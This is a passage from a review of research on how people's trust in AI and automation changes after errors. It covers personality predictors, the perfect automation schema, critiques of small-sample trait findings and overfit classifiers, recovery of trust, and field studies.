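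Stable differences between people may also explain one of the study's main findings. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next, and Biswas and colleagues concluded that people carry expectations over between tasks. But when they compared each person only with themselves, the figure fell to 0.4 points and was not statistically significant, so some people may have been more optimistic about the AI in every task. This check is rough because each person changed tasks only twice.

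Propensity to trust also affected reliance directly. Among people with the same current belief about the AI's accuracy, those with a higher propensity to trust were more likely to let it answer for them. So two people can learn the same thing from an error and still differ in how much they rely on the AI afterward.

### The spread of trust after an error

If people react differently to errors, their trust should vary more after an error than after a flawless performance. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, compared how much trust varied in the two cases. Each of 157 participants played a student planning a course schedule with a human adviser. In half of the conditions, the adviser at first missed an invalid course choice. The adviser later caught the mistake by checking a rule book in some of these conditions, and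 an AI pointed it out in others, so everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

Participants then rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 100. Ratings varied more among those who had seen an error (standard deviation 23.9 points) than among those who had not (16.9 points; p = .001). Ratings of the adviser's expertise and of willingness to use the adviser again also varied more after an error. Ratings of the adviser's integrity and benevolence did not vary significantly more.

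Ratings near the top of the scale have less room to vary, which explains part of this difference. Average trust was about 84 without an error and 68 with one, so the largest possible standard deviations are roughly 37 and 47 points. The observed spread was 46% of the maximum without an error and 51% with one, a much smaller difference than in the raw figures. The same correction has less effect in the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, where the spread of final trust was 39% of the maximum with the 90% reliable aid and 52% with the 70% reliable aid.

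The experiment also provides only indirect evidence about automation, because the human adviser made the errors and the AI made none. The spread of trust in the AI did not differ significantly between people who had seen the adviser err and people who had not, but Kim and colleagues had not planned this comparison as a main test. Each person gave only one set of ratings, so the study can't distinguish people who lost trust from people who had little to begin with.

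### Predictions compared with trust ratings

Asking people to predict an AI's answers can reveal differences that trust ratings miss. In the reversed version of Li and Steyvers's task, the AI was right half the time for everyone. A participant who had learned which answers to reject and one who had not could both have rated their trust at 50 throughout. Unlike trust ratings, predictions can also be scored as right or wrong, so researchers can pay people for accuracy and see who is miscalibrated.

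The models also separate factors that a single trust rating combines. Someone may report low trust because they started with low trust, because they learn quickly from errors, or because they have decided that the AI's confidence means nothing. The remedy depends on the reason. A record of the AI's past performance might help someone who started with low trust, but someone who dismisses the AI's confidence needs to know when that confidence is informative.

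Trust ratings have advantages too. A slider gives a number on every trial, whereas a judgement of "right" or "wrong" contains so little information that researchers have to use data from the rest of the group to estimate one person's learning rates. Ratings can also reflect how serious an error would be, whereas in Li and Steyvers's experiment there was no penalty for a wrong answer from the AI if the participant had predicted it.

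Besides asking participants for their beliefs about the AI's accuracy, Biswas and colleagues had them rate their trust in it after every trial and recorded whether they let it answer for them. The published analyses concentrate on the beliefs and the decisions to delegate. The trust ratings could show whether some people lose trust after an error even when their estimate of the AI's accuracy stays the same.

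## Personality and attitudes as predictors

Fitting a learning model to someone takes dozens of their judgements, and by then they have already seen the system make mistakes. People can complete a questionnaire in a few minutes, before they use the system. If their answers showed who is likely to lose trust steeply after an error, or never to trust the system much, designers could prepare for those people.

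Much of this research uses the Big Five personality traits: extraversion (being outgoing and energetic), agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious, angry or sad) and openness to experience. Some questionnaires score neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability, or list openness as "intellect" or "imagination".

### Personality and snapshot trust

In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) describe a 2008 study by Merritt and Ilgen in which people who were more extraverted, or readier to trust in general, trusted the automation more, particularly early on, when they had little experience with it. For neuroticism, Bhat and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Szalma and Taylor of how the Big Five relate to responses to automation.

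*Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) combined 120 studies of trust in AI and averaged the correlations between trust and each trait. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly.

| Trait | Average correlation with trust in AI | 95% confidence interval | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
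| Propensity to trust | .25 | .09 to .41 | 12 | 3,413 |
| Emotional stability | .11 | .06 to .17 | 6 | 2,081 |
| Extraversion | .11 | −.01 to .22 | 5 | 1,833 |
| Agreeableness | .10 | .06 to .15 | 5 | 1,833 |
| Openness | .04 | −.26 to .35 | 5 | 1,833 |
| Conscientiousness | −.05 | −.14 to .03 | 13 | 2,273 |

These correlations are small. If people's trust ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, someone whose extraversion is one standard deviation above average would trust the AI about 2 points more than average, and someone equally high in propensity to trust about 5 points more. A person who is more extraverted than most has about a 54% chance of also being more trusting than most, compared with 50% if extraversion and trust were unrelated.

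Yu's category for propensity covers a general readiness to trust others, so questionnaires specifically about machines may predict trust in AI better. Attitudes to technology had a much higher average correlation with trust in AI (.65), but this is less useful than it looks because the two are already close in meaning.

Single studies often report larger effects, and sometimes opposite ones. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* reviews two such findings on automated driving. One team found that extraverts trusted the car less, while another found that they indirectly trusted it more because they trusted people more. In a Japanese survey, *GAAIS-J* (2025), more conscientious people had more positive attitudes to AI (a correlation of .30). But among the 114 students in *Trusting the Machine*, conscientiousness predicted a lower propensity to trust AI, as did neuroticism.

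Personality may also be more closely related to what people report than to what they do. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* (Sharan and Romano, 2020) cites a study in which the Big Five predicted people's beliefs about whom to trust and their intentions, but not their behaviour, while propensity to trust predicted all three. It also cites a trust-game experiment in which personality did predict behaviour, so whether personality predicts behaviour remains open.

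Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in machines*, came closer to studying change because they measured trust twice. Participants, 80 using a computer screen and 87 using virtual reality, piloted a simulated aircraft past a series of detection points with the help of four AI-controlled drones. They rated their trust in the drones from 1 to 7 after a short training flight and again after the full mission.

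Extraverts trusted the drones more before the mission in both versions, with a correlation of .32 each time. After the on-screen mission, the correlation was .19 and no longer significant. In that version, emotional stability was unrelated to trust beforehand, but emotionally stable people trusted the drones more afterwards (a correlation of .29), even when the analysis held their earlier trust constant (p = .003).

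This is one of the few hints that a trait affects how trust changes, but it is weak because Zhu and colleagues report the effect only for the screen version. They also did not control what went wrong on each mission, so anxious participants may simply have had worse flights.

### The perfect automation schema

Neuroticism and extraversion are very general traits, whereas the perfect automation schema consists of two beliefs specifically about machines. The first, called high expectations, is that automation performs almost perfectly. The second, called all-or-none thinking, is that automation either works perfectly or is useless, so a single error is enough to judge it useless. In 2015, Merritt and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures both.

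All-or-none thinking should produce a steep fall in trust after an error, and a calculation shows why. Two drivers both expect a new navigation app to be right on about 94% of trips. The first thinks in all-or-none terms. For this driver there is a 90% chance that the app works, in which case it is right 99% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is useless and right only half the time. After one wrong route, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the app works as

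(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.15

and the driver's expected accuracy drops from 94% to 57%.

The second driver believes that app quality varies by degrees, and is about as confident in the 94% estimate as if it came from 20 earlier trips. The same wrong route lowers the estimate to 18.8/21, or about 90%. Both drivers had high expectations, so high expectations alone do not cause the steep fall. The first driver's trust falls so far because they believe an app either works or doesn't.

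That driver could also regain trust quickly. Ten correct routes in a row would bring the driver's estimate of the chance that the app works back above 99%. But if the app is wrong on every third trip, the driver soon decides it is useless and keeps that view. In Chung and Yang's experiment, the detector was wrong in at least 30 trials out of 100, so strong all-or-none thinkers should have ended up as disbelievers.

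The best direct evidence comes from Merritt and colleagues (2015), who had people work with imperfect automated aids in two studies. All-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine is either perfect or broken, was associated with larger falls in trust after errors, but high expectations were not. Gallimore and colleagues summarise the same research as linking all-or-none beliefs to higher trust. The two findings are compatible, since someone with these beliefs may trust a machine completely until its first error. Gallimore and colleagues also describe work by Lyons and Guznov (2018) in which high expectations were associated with higher trust in three studies.

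The studies of trust dynamics add little support. Chung and Yang's disbelievers had the highest average for all-or-none thinking (2.00 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.80 for Bayesian decision makers and 1.79 for oscillators), but the difference was not significant. With only 25 disbelievers, the study had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Bhat and colleagues measured both parts of the schema and report a difference only for high expectations.

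Neither study tested the prediction, which concerns how far trust falls after an error. If a disbeliever's trust starts near zero, it cannot fall far, whatever they think about automation. Chung and Yang's data could be used to test the prediction, because every participant answered the questionnaire and then rated their trust after at least 30 failures.

Another problem is that few people in their sample seem to have held the schema. Average scores for high expectations were also low, between 1.55 and 2.14 out of 5 depending on the group. Most participants apparently did not believe that automation is nearly perfect, so there may have been hardly anyone whom an error could disillusion.

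### Profiles of people who use generative AI

Surveys of chatbot users have also produced groupings. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, surveyed 1,426 users in China and the United States with a new 22-item questionnaire. It separately measures trust in the AI's competence, emotional trust (such as regarding the AI as a friend), belief in its good intentions and integrity, and perceived risk. They then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method related to clustering that estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group.

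| Profile | Share | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum low-risk trusters | 53.7% | High trust of every kind, low perceived risk |
| Moderate trusters | 24.7% | Middling on everything |
| Uncertain distrusters | 7.4% | Middling trust in competence, little emotional trust or belief in good intentions |
| Rational trusters | 6.0% | High trust in competence and integrity, little emotional trust, low perceived risk |
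| Full-spectrum distrusters | 4.6% | Low trust of every kind, high perceived risk |
| Full-spectrum high-risk trusters | 3.7% | High trust of every kind, high perceived risk |

The same six profiles appeared in a separate sample of 1,546 people. Choosing six still involved some judgement, because one standard measure of fit kept improving with seven or eight profiles.

Each person answered the survey only once, so it measured their trust at one moment, not how they update it. A high-risk truster might give up on a chatbot after one bad mistake, or might have expected the mistake. Sun and colleagues suggest that some profiles could be stages people pass through as they gain experience. Testing this would require surveying the same people over time.

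Most predictors of a person's profile were habits and attitudes. People who used AI more often for emotional support, considered it more important in their lives, or knew more about it were more likely to be low-risk trusters than moderate ones. Any of these could result from trusting AI rather than cause it.

The survey shows a limit of the trust slider used in the laboratory studies. High-risk and low-risk trusters might choose the same slider position, although the high-risk group sees much more danger in the technology.

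### Two studies of trust dynamics, trait by trait

Only the experiments by Bhat and colleagues and by Chung and Yang compare personality across the three types. In both, participants answered the questionnaires before the task. Bhat and colleagues measured eight variables: the Big Five, propensity to trust, and the two parts of the perfect automation schema. Chung and Yang measured 28, including cultural values, mood, attention, decision-making style, risk-taking, reasoning and attitudes to autonomous systems.

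The table gives the p values for differences among the three types, along with Chung and Yang's group averages. Bhat and colleagues did not publish averages.

| Trait | Bhat and colleagues: p | Chung and Yang: p | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High expectations (out of 5) | .006 | .008 | 1.88 | 1.55 | 2.14 |
| Extraversion (out of 5) | .011 | .050 | 2.99 | 2.74 | 3.54 |
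| Agreeableness (out of 5) | .048 | Not significant | 3.99 | 3.90 | 3.96 |
| Intellect (out of 5) | .08 | .029 | 3.77 | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Neuroticism (out of 5) | No difference reported | .046 | 2.67 | 3.09 | 2.61 |
| Propensity to trust (out of 5) | .06 | Between .05 and .10 | 3.29 | 3.05 | 3.13 |
| Performance expectancy (out of 7) | Not measured | .010 | 5.73 | 5.24 | 6.07 |
| Positive affect (out of 5) | Not measured | .019 | 2.80 | 2.75 | 3.37 |
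| Masculinity (out of 5) | Not measured | .020 | 1.81 | 1.68 | 2.38 |

Performance expectancy is the belief that using autonomous systems would improve one's work. Positive affect means cheerfulness, enthusiasm and energy. "Masculinity" is a score on a cultural values questionnaire that measures belief in traditional roles for men and women, so a woman can score high on it.

The most consistent finding is that, in both studies, disbelievers had significantly lower expectations of automation than Bayesian decision makers and oscillators did. This makes sense because people who expect little from automation are likely to start with low trust, as the disbelievers did.

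Extraversion also differed between groups in both experiments, though less clearly. Disbelievers were less extraverted than oscillators (p = .009 in the first experiment and .045 in the second), but Bayesian decision makers did not differ significantly from either group in either experiment. Chung and Yang's overall result for extraversion was also borderline, as their published test statistic, F(2, 127) = 3.06, corresponds to a p value of about .0504.

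The agreeableness finding does not recur in Chung and Yang's study, where group averages differ by at most 0.09 points on a five-point scale. The neuroticism finding appears only in the larger study, although both used the same 20-item personality questionnaire. Even in that study, the direct comparison between disbelievers and Bayesian decision makers narrowly missed significance (p = .053). However, the finding agrees with Yu's average for emotional stability, so it may well be real.

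Intellect and propensity to trust were each nearly significant in the smaller study, and intellect was significant in the larger one. Performance expectancy, positive affect and masculinity have each been tested only once.

The traits that distinguish disbelievers relate more to their initial level of trust than to how their trust changes. Low expectations, low performance expectancy and high neuroticism would all be expected in people who simply trust machines less, and earlier research had linked such traits to trust measured at a single point in time.

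A trait that predicted oscillation would be more informative, since oscillators stand out for how their ratings change. Chung and Yang found that oscillators scored higher on masculinity, positive affect, extraversion and intellect. The last three results are a little puzzling because, as Chung and Yang note, earlier studies had linked these traits to higher trust rather than to unstable trust. Outgoing and cheerful people might react more strongly to each outcome, or they might just use a wider range of the rating scale.

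These findings rest on 14 people. The oscillators' average for masculinity has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 3.0, which includes the Bayesian decision makers' average of 1.81. Oscillators also had the highest or lowest average on 23 of the 28 dimensions, but a small group often has extreme averages by chance because its averages are the least precise.

### Twenty-eight tests

If two or more groups do not really differ on a trait, a test at the usual threshold of .05 will still find a significant difference 5% of the time. Chung and Yang ran 28 such tests. If no trait had anything to do with the types, the expected number of significant results would be

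28 × 0.05 = 1.4

and, with independent tests, the chance of at least one would be 76%.

The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/28, or 0.0018. The smallest p value in the study was .008, so none of the seven traits passes. None passes the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure either, which is designed to keep false findings to 5% of those reported.

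Seven significant results are far more than the 1.4 expected by chance. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce seven or more in only about one study in 2,800. They are not independent, because cheerful people also tend to be outgoing, and a few unusual oscillators could push several related traits over the threshold together. Even so, the types probably differ in some respects, though the study can't show which of the seven traits actually differ.

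The evidence for high expectations is stronger than for the other six because Bhat and colleagues had already found the same difference. Testing only their three significant traits in a new sample would require a threshold of .017 (.05 divided by three). High expectations meets that threshold (p = .008), but extraversion and agreeableness do not. In the earlier study, high expectations also narrowly meets the Bonferroni threshold for eight measures (.00625), with a p value of .0062 calculated from the published test statistic.

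Chung and Yang describe their approach as exploratory and did not single out these three traits beforehand, which weakens this reading. Still, the result has now appeared twice, with the same pattern between groups both times, and no other trait has as much evidence behind it.

A real difference between groups can also be a poor guide to individuals. Disbelievers' expectations were about 0.6 of a standard deviation lower than Bayesian decision makers', so a randomly chosen disbeliever would have lower expectations than a randomly chosen Bayesian decision maker only about two times in three. The three types together account for around 7% of the variation in high expectations.

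### Can a questionnaire predict someone's type?

Combining weak predictors can sometimes produce a good one, so Chung and Yang built a decision tree from the seven significant traits. The tree predicts a person's type through a series of yes-or-no questions about their scores, with a reported accuracy of 70.0%.

That is no better than guessing without the traits. Labeling every participant a Bayesian decision maker would be correct 70.0% of the time (91 of 130).

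The 70.0% accuracy also does not seem to have been measured on new people. Chung and Yang trained the tree on 80% of their participants and kept the other 20%, or 26 people, for testing. But 18 correct predictions out of 26 would be 69.2%, and 19 would be 73.1%. The figure fits 91 correct predictions out of all 130 participants.

The other published results also appear to include the 104 people used to train the tree. The tree reportedly identified 88% of disbelievers and 100% of oscillators, which matches 22 of the 25 disbelievers and all 14 oscillators in the whole sample. A random test set of 26 people would typically contain only about five disbelievers and three oscillators.

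A decision tree can appear more accurate than it is when tested on its training cases, because it can fit the details of individual cases. This tree allowed up to six successive splits and groups as small as one person. It may therefore have identified all 14 oscillators from their particular combinations of scores rather than from anything oscillators have in common.

If the tree classified 91 people correctly, including 22 disbelievers and all 14 oscillators, it identified only 55 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers and must have assigned the other 36 to one of the two minority types. About half of the people it labelled disbelievers or oscillators would then have been neither, even though most of the sample had been used to build the tree.

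In 2024 the same researchers had compared five other classification methods on the same seven traits. They kept the proportions of the three types the same in the training and test sets, so the 26 people in the test set should have included 18 Bayesian decision makers. Labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have scored 69.2%. Four of the five methods scored 73.1%, classifying one more person correctly, and the fifth scored 69.2%.

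Two of the methods that reached 73.1%, logistic regression and a support vector machine, put nearly everyone in the majority group. The researchers preferred a third, the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, because it identified 20 of the 25 disbelievers and 12 of the 14 oscillators in the whole sample.

The split suggests a possible explanation. The training set should have contained 20 disbelievers and 11 oscillators, and the test set five and three. Suppose the random forest had memorised every training case, then correctly classified none of the disbelievers, one of the oscillators and all 18 Bayesian decision makers in the test set. Across both sets, it would have correctly classified 20 disbelievers and 12 oscillators, and its test accuracy would have been 19 out of 26, or 73.1%.

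These figures match the published ones exactly. Other combinations could also produce them, but the results are consistent with a classifier that could barely recognise a minority type in new people.

Even the scores on the test sets are probably too favourable, because the test participants' data helped determine which traits the classifier would use. The researchers chose the seven traits because they differed among the types in the full sample of 130 people.

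Researchers have to select the traits using only the people in the training set. Otherwise, even meaningless traits can seem to predict a person's type. If 130 people were each given 28 random numbers, and researchers used all 130 people to pick the numbers that differed most between the types, a classifier trained on 104 of the people would tend to do better than chance on the other 26.

### Finding the minority groups

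Chung and Yang could reasonably reply that overall accuracy is the wrong standard, because labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker is right 70% of the time but never identifies a disbeliever or an oscillator, the people a designer most wants to know about. Similarly, a screening test for a rare disease is useful because it finds people who have the disease, even if telling every patient that they were healthy would be right more often.

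This is a good argument for judging a classifier by two other measures: recall, the share of actual disbelievers or oscillators it finds, and precision, the share of people it flags who really belong to the type. How much precision matters depends on how the classification is used. Showing someone an unnecessary explanation does little harm, but withholding a useful alert because a questionnaire mislabelled them as an oscillator could be harmful.

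But the argument only works if the recall holds for new participants, and recall among people the classifier was trained on is very weak evidence of that. Before testing the classifier on new participants, the researchers would have to fix the list of traits, the classifier, and the boundaries between the types. Otherwise a new round of clustering would move the boundaries, and the classifier would be tested on different types from the ones it was trained to predict.

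The test would also have to be much larger. With three oscillators in a test set, recall can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need around 60 oscillators. Oscillators made up 11% of Chung and Yang's sample, so at that rate researchers would have to recruit about 570 participants. For disbelievers, about 320 participants would be enough.

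The seven traits should also have to outperform simpler predictors, such as the four-question score for high expectations alone or people's trust ratings after briefly using the system. Disbelievers report low trust from the beginning, so their first few ratings might identify them better than any personality questionnaire. Oscillators would take longer to recognise from their ratings, so a questionnaire that worked would be more useful for identifying them.

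## Recovery and lasting differences in longer use

Most experiments that found differences between people lasted about an hour or less. Someone whose trust falls steeply in that hour may recover by the next day or avoid the system for years. Studies of recovery begin with the minutes after an error, once the system is working properly again.

### Recovery during a drive

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, followed 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving through three simulator drives of about 15 minutes each. The car drove itself along 33 km of motorway while participants watched YouTube videos on a tablet, but they remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early in the drive for 20 people (at 4.3 and 9.4 km) and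 late for the other 20 (at 21.6 and 26.7 km).

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times per drive. Ebinger and colleagues analysed recovery only in the early group, who had roughly ten minutes of faultless driving after the second swerve. Trust fell after the first swerve, but it was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising until the sixth rating. The researchers conclude that trust recovered fully. Eye-tracking glasses showed that people watched the road more after the first swerve and then less again, and this change was over sooner than the recovery in trust.

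These are averages for about 20 people, so some may have ended the drive with less trust than they started with, and others with more.

The initial loss of trust, measured relative to each person's trust just before the swerve, varied widely. The average loss was 31% in the early group and 35% in the late group, with standard deviations of 27 and 21 percentage points. In the early group, the range within one standard deviation of the average runs from a 4% loss to a 58% loss. Part of this spread comes from the coarse scale, because a one-point drop is a 17% loss for someone who starts at 6 and a 33% loss for someone who starts at 3. Ebinger and colleagues did not test whether age, personality or anything else predicted who lost more, or whether the people who lost most took longest to recover.

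The similar losses in the two groups are awkward for the Beta model, in which the share of trust that a failure removes is

relative loss = failure weight / (α + β + failure weight)

In the Beta model, α and β grow with experience, so a late failure should remove a smaller share of trust than an early one. With a constant learning rate, the share would be the same at any time, which is closer to what happened. But with 20 people in each group, the data are also compatible with a late loss up to about 12 percentage points smaller than the early one, so they don't rule out the Beta model.

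Recovery is not always complete. In the experiment with a self-driving car at ten intersections, Liu and colleagues found that trust typically rose less after the car's errors than during the first stretch of good driving. They think this is because participants had by then realised the car could make mistakes.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied recovery after a longer period of unreliable advice. Their 131 participants sorted 216 images, either geometric shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated. They worked alone in one session and in another received advice that the researchers had prepared but presented as an AI's. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% over the next 72, and 90% again for the last 72.

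Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′ (d-prime), which is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as they tell the two categories apart better. It averaged 2.0 before the bad spell, about 1.35 during it and 2.0 afterwards, or about 84%, 75% and 84% correct for someone who doesn't favour either answer. Working alone, participants had averaged 0.95, or about 68% correct. If they had stopped using the advice after the bad spell, their performance should have fallen back towards that level. They also reported using the advice as much at the end as at the beginning, but according to Peters and Scharlau, their ratings of trust and distrust did not return to their earlier levels.

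A person can therefore report lasting distrust on a rating scale without showing it in their behaviour. This need not be inconsistent, because someone who gets 68% of answers right alone has good reason to follow an adviser that is right 90% of the time, even if they have become warier of it. Similarly, in the driving study, people's attention to the road returned to normal while their trust was still rising.

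The evidence about trust ratings is weaker than the evidence about performance. The abstract of *Interacting with fallible AI* describes a rise in trust after the advice got worse, but the results section and conclusion describe a fall. The ratings may also have recovered more than Peters and Scharlau concluded. Their regression compared the rating at the end of the bad spell with both earlier and later ratings, so the comparisons overlapped. If they entered these comparisons in the standard way, the published coefficients imply that about three quarters of the shift in trust had reversed by the end.

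Even so, the ratings did reflect differences between people. Participants with higher average trust more often switched from the answer they had chosen alone to the AI's (a correlation of .43). They also gained more from correct advice (.38) and were harmed more by incorrect advice (−.39). Trust ratings can therefore help identify people who rely heavily on an AI, but still be a poor guide to whether someone has gone back to using it after an error.

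### Five sessions with the same AI

Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, had 53 volunteers search for soldiers in photographs. The five sessions were two days apart, so the study lasted two weeks at most, although the abstract gives the duration as several weeks. For each of the 30 images in a session, participants made an initial judgment, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the first image and after every ten.

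Participants received feedback only on the following day. All three groups learned how they ranked against other participants. One group also received its own scores and the AI's, and another saw six of the previous day's images with the correct answer and an explanation of the AI's recommendation. The third group received only the ranking. The delay in feedback makes the experiment more like ordinary work than laboratory tasks are when people learn the answer within seconds.

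Fer and colleagues trained several machine-learning models to predict the trust ratings. The best was a decision tree with 12 variables, which explained about 70% of the variation and had a typical error of 0.66 points. They then removed one variable at a time to see which mattered.

| Variable removed | Variation in trust explained |
|---|---|
| None | 69.9% |
| Trust before the first image | 52.0% |
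| The participant's identity | 60.7% |
| How often the final decision matched the AI's advice in the last ten images | 67.7% |
| Type of feedback | 67.8% |

Starting trust and identity made more difference than any other variable. People who trusted the AI more than others did at first evidently still tended to do so days later.

This is evidence of lasting differences in how much people trust automation, but not in how they react to errors. Knowing who gave a rating would help predict it even if everyone lost half a point after every error. The model must also have been tested on people whose other ratings it had already used, because a participant number can't help predict a new person's trust. Each person has only one value for starting trust, so the decision tree could also use that value partly to identify them.

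Fer and colleagues excluded the first session from their analysis because trust varied much more in it than in later sessions. That was reasonable for their purpose, but many laboratory experiments have only one session. Some of the individual differences observed in those experiments may be present only while people are still deciding how much to trust the automation. Comparing each person's reactions in the first and fifth sessions would show how many of those differences last.

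### How small differences can grow

Differences between people could also increase with time. In *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations* (Li, 2023), 24 people spent two sessions on different days running a system that removed carbon dioxide from a simulated space habitat. A conversational agent advised them, reliably in one condition and unreliably in the other. Trust averaged 5.8 out of 7 (SD 0.9) for the reliable agent and 4.4 (SD 1.4) for the unreliable one. Trust hardly changed in some people and fell dramatically in others.

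Li compared several statistical models of these ratings. A model that included only each person's general level of trust explained 40% of the variation. Adding questionnaire scores for propensity to trust and for complacency about automation raised this to 41%. Replacing the questionnaire scores with the agent's reliability and the amount of experience raised it to 68%. In the best model, which explained 84%, the effect of reliability could depend on experience and differ from person to person.

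Li concludes that the history of interaction explains the divergence better than individual differences do. The idea comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which a slight change can send a system down a quite different path (a bifurcation). But the best model gives each person their own reaction to an unreliable agent, which is also an individual difference. Two questionnaires failed to predict these reactions, but that doesn't show where the reactions came from. With 24 participants, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate association between the reactions and either questionnaire's scores.

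Li compares this problem to one in research on accidents. People who have had one accident are more likely to have another. They may have been careless all along, or the first accident may have changed how they behave. Similarly, someone who distrusts a system after a year may be a wary person, or may have happened to encounter errors in the first week.

Bad luck can have a lasting effect because people who distrust a system use it less and so see less of its performance. Lee and See described this loop. Suppose two people follow the Beta model with the same parameters (α₀ = 5.5, β₀ = 4.5 and both weights equal to 1). The system is right 80% of the time, and each person uses it only while their trust is at least 0.5.

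The first person begins with a success, which raises their trust from 0.55 to 0.59. They keep using the system, and their trust gradually approaches 0.80 unless they encounter a run of failures. The second person begins with two failures, as one user in 25 does, and their trust drops to 0.46. They stop using the system, so they get no new evidence and their trust stays there. Although the two started out identical, a researcher who met them a year later might call one a Bayesian decision maker and the other a disbeliever.

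In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee used a computer simulation of teams whose members take turns, gain their own experience of the automation and discuss it with each other. Despite these discussions, members' trust did not settle at similar values, which was consistent with data from human participants. Renata and Lee call this behaviour contingent, meaning that small disturbances lead to different endpoints. Earlier research had assumed that trust within a team converges, but those studies usually lasted hours or days.

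The simulation was designed with long missions in mind, such as deep-space exploration. It can show that plausible rules lead people's trust to drift apart, but not how often this would happen in real crews. It also qualifies the Beta model's prediction that people with equal weights eventually agree, since they will do so only if they all keep seeing how the system performs.

### Records from everyday work

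There is little evidence from deployed systems on how individuals change after an error. More of the evidence from these systems describes how a whole workforce behaves or what individuals remember when interviewed.

In one of the larger field studies, an algorithm advised drivers for an Asian ridesharing platform on where to find passengers. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that drivers followed the advice less when it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time of day, or when other drivers were doing something else. Good outcomes from following the algorithm made them more likely to follow it later. The drivers' income was at stake, and because each driver has a different history, two drivers could reasonably respond differently to the same recommendation.

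It is harder to say whether the drivers trusted the algorithm too little, because the recommendations in *Algorithm Aversion* were meant to make the whole platform more efficient, which was not always in the individual driver's interest. A driver who ignored a recommendation may have judged correctly that following it would cost them money.

Overrides are an uncertain sign of distrust in other workplaces too. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) describes interviews with logistics experts, some of whom had worked with an AI planning system since its introduction several years earlier. Their trust grew over time even though they could readily point out the system's flaws. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that growth by making the system harder to understand and control. The experts also overrode decisions they knew to be correct to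 protect their colleagues' well-being, and in a log these overrides would look the same as a loss of trust.

McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, found that managers who plan for customer demand made larger adjustments after poor forecasts from an AI than after poor forecasts from a traditional model with identical performance. This is an average difference, so it doesn't show whether a few managers reacted much more strongly to the AI's errors or most reacted slightly more strongly.

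Users may also respond to errors in ways that a count of overrides would miss. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyses posts by users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a person's behalf. When the agent worked sometimes and failed at other times, these users typically kept it but switched to a different underlying model, moved it to another host or gave it less ambitious tasks. They might have used the agent as often as before, although they no longer expected it to behave consistently.

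A 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* examined how the effect of AI assistance on performance varied among radiologists. This is a separate question from how a radiologist's reliance on AI changes after it makes a mistake.

### Errors discovered late

Laboratory participants usually learn within seconds that the system was wrong, but a doctor may find out weeks later, when a patient returns, or never. The doctor will keep using the system for many other patients in the meantime, so their decisions will show no change at the time of the error. Researchers would need to know when each user learned of each error, but ordinary usage logs seldom record this.

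People can miss errors even when feedback is prompt. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The physicians saw the results of each treatment but struggled to learn from them that all the patients were equally sensitive. A doctor who keeps relying on a faulty system may be forgiving of its errors or may not have noticed any, and the records look the same in both cases.

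### Users who leave the data

People who lose trust in a tool often stop using it if they can, so they disappear from its logs. Suppose 100 people try a new AI assistant. Seventy rate their trust at 80 out of 100 and 30 rate it at 30, so the average is 65. After a serious error, the 30 leave and everyone else's trust falls by 5 points. The average among the remaining users is now 75, which is 10 points higher than before, although nobody's trust has gone up.

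The same problem can make errors seem to encourage use. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) used survival analysis, which models the time until an event, to examine when students stopped using the chatbot. Unintended or inconsistent answers had a hazard ratio of 0.01, which taken literally means that students who received them quit at one hundredth the rate of other students. The paper describes this as resilience, with students asking for corrections and checking the answers.

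Some students probably were resilient, but people who stay longer also have more chances to encounter an error. If one conversation in 20 contains an inconsistent answer, a student's chance of having seen one is about 10% after two conversations and 99% after 100. Asking the chatbot to write code had a hazard ratio almost as low, at 0.02, as one would expect if heavy users do more of everything. A fairer analysis would compare students who had used the chatbot equally often until one of them encountered an error.

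Comparisons between regular and occasional users have a similar weakness. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on the first five months of an AI tool for research on policy and development. People who returned for several sessions said it saved them 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week, considerably more than one-time users reported. The study suggests that people become more efficient and develop habits of checking as they use the tool. But people the tool served badly had little reason to return, and some participants said they turned to other tools when it kept declining to answer. The tool also declined 40–70% of questions at first but fewer than 10% after its library grew from 50 reports to more than 4,000, so early and late users were judging practically different systems.

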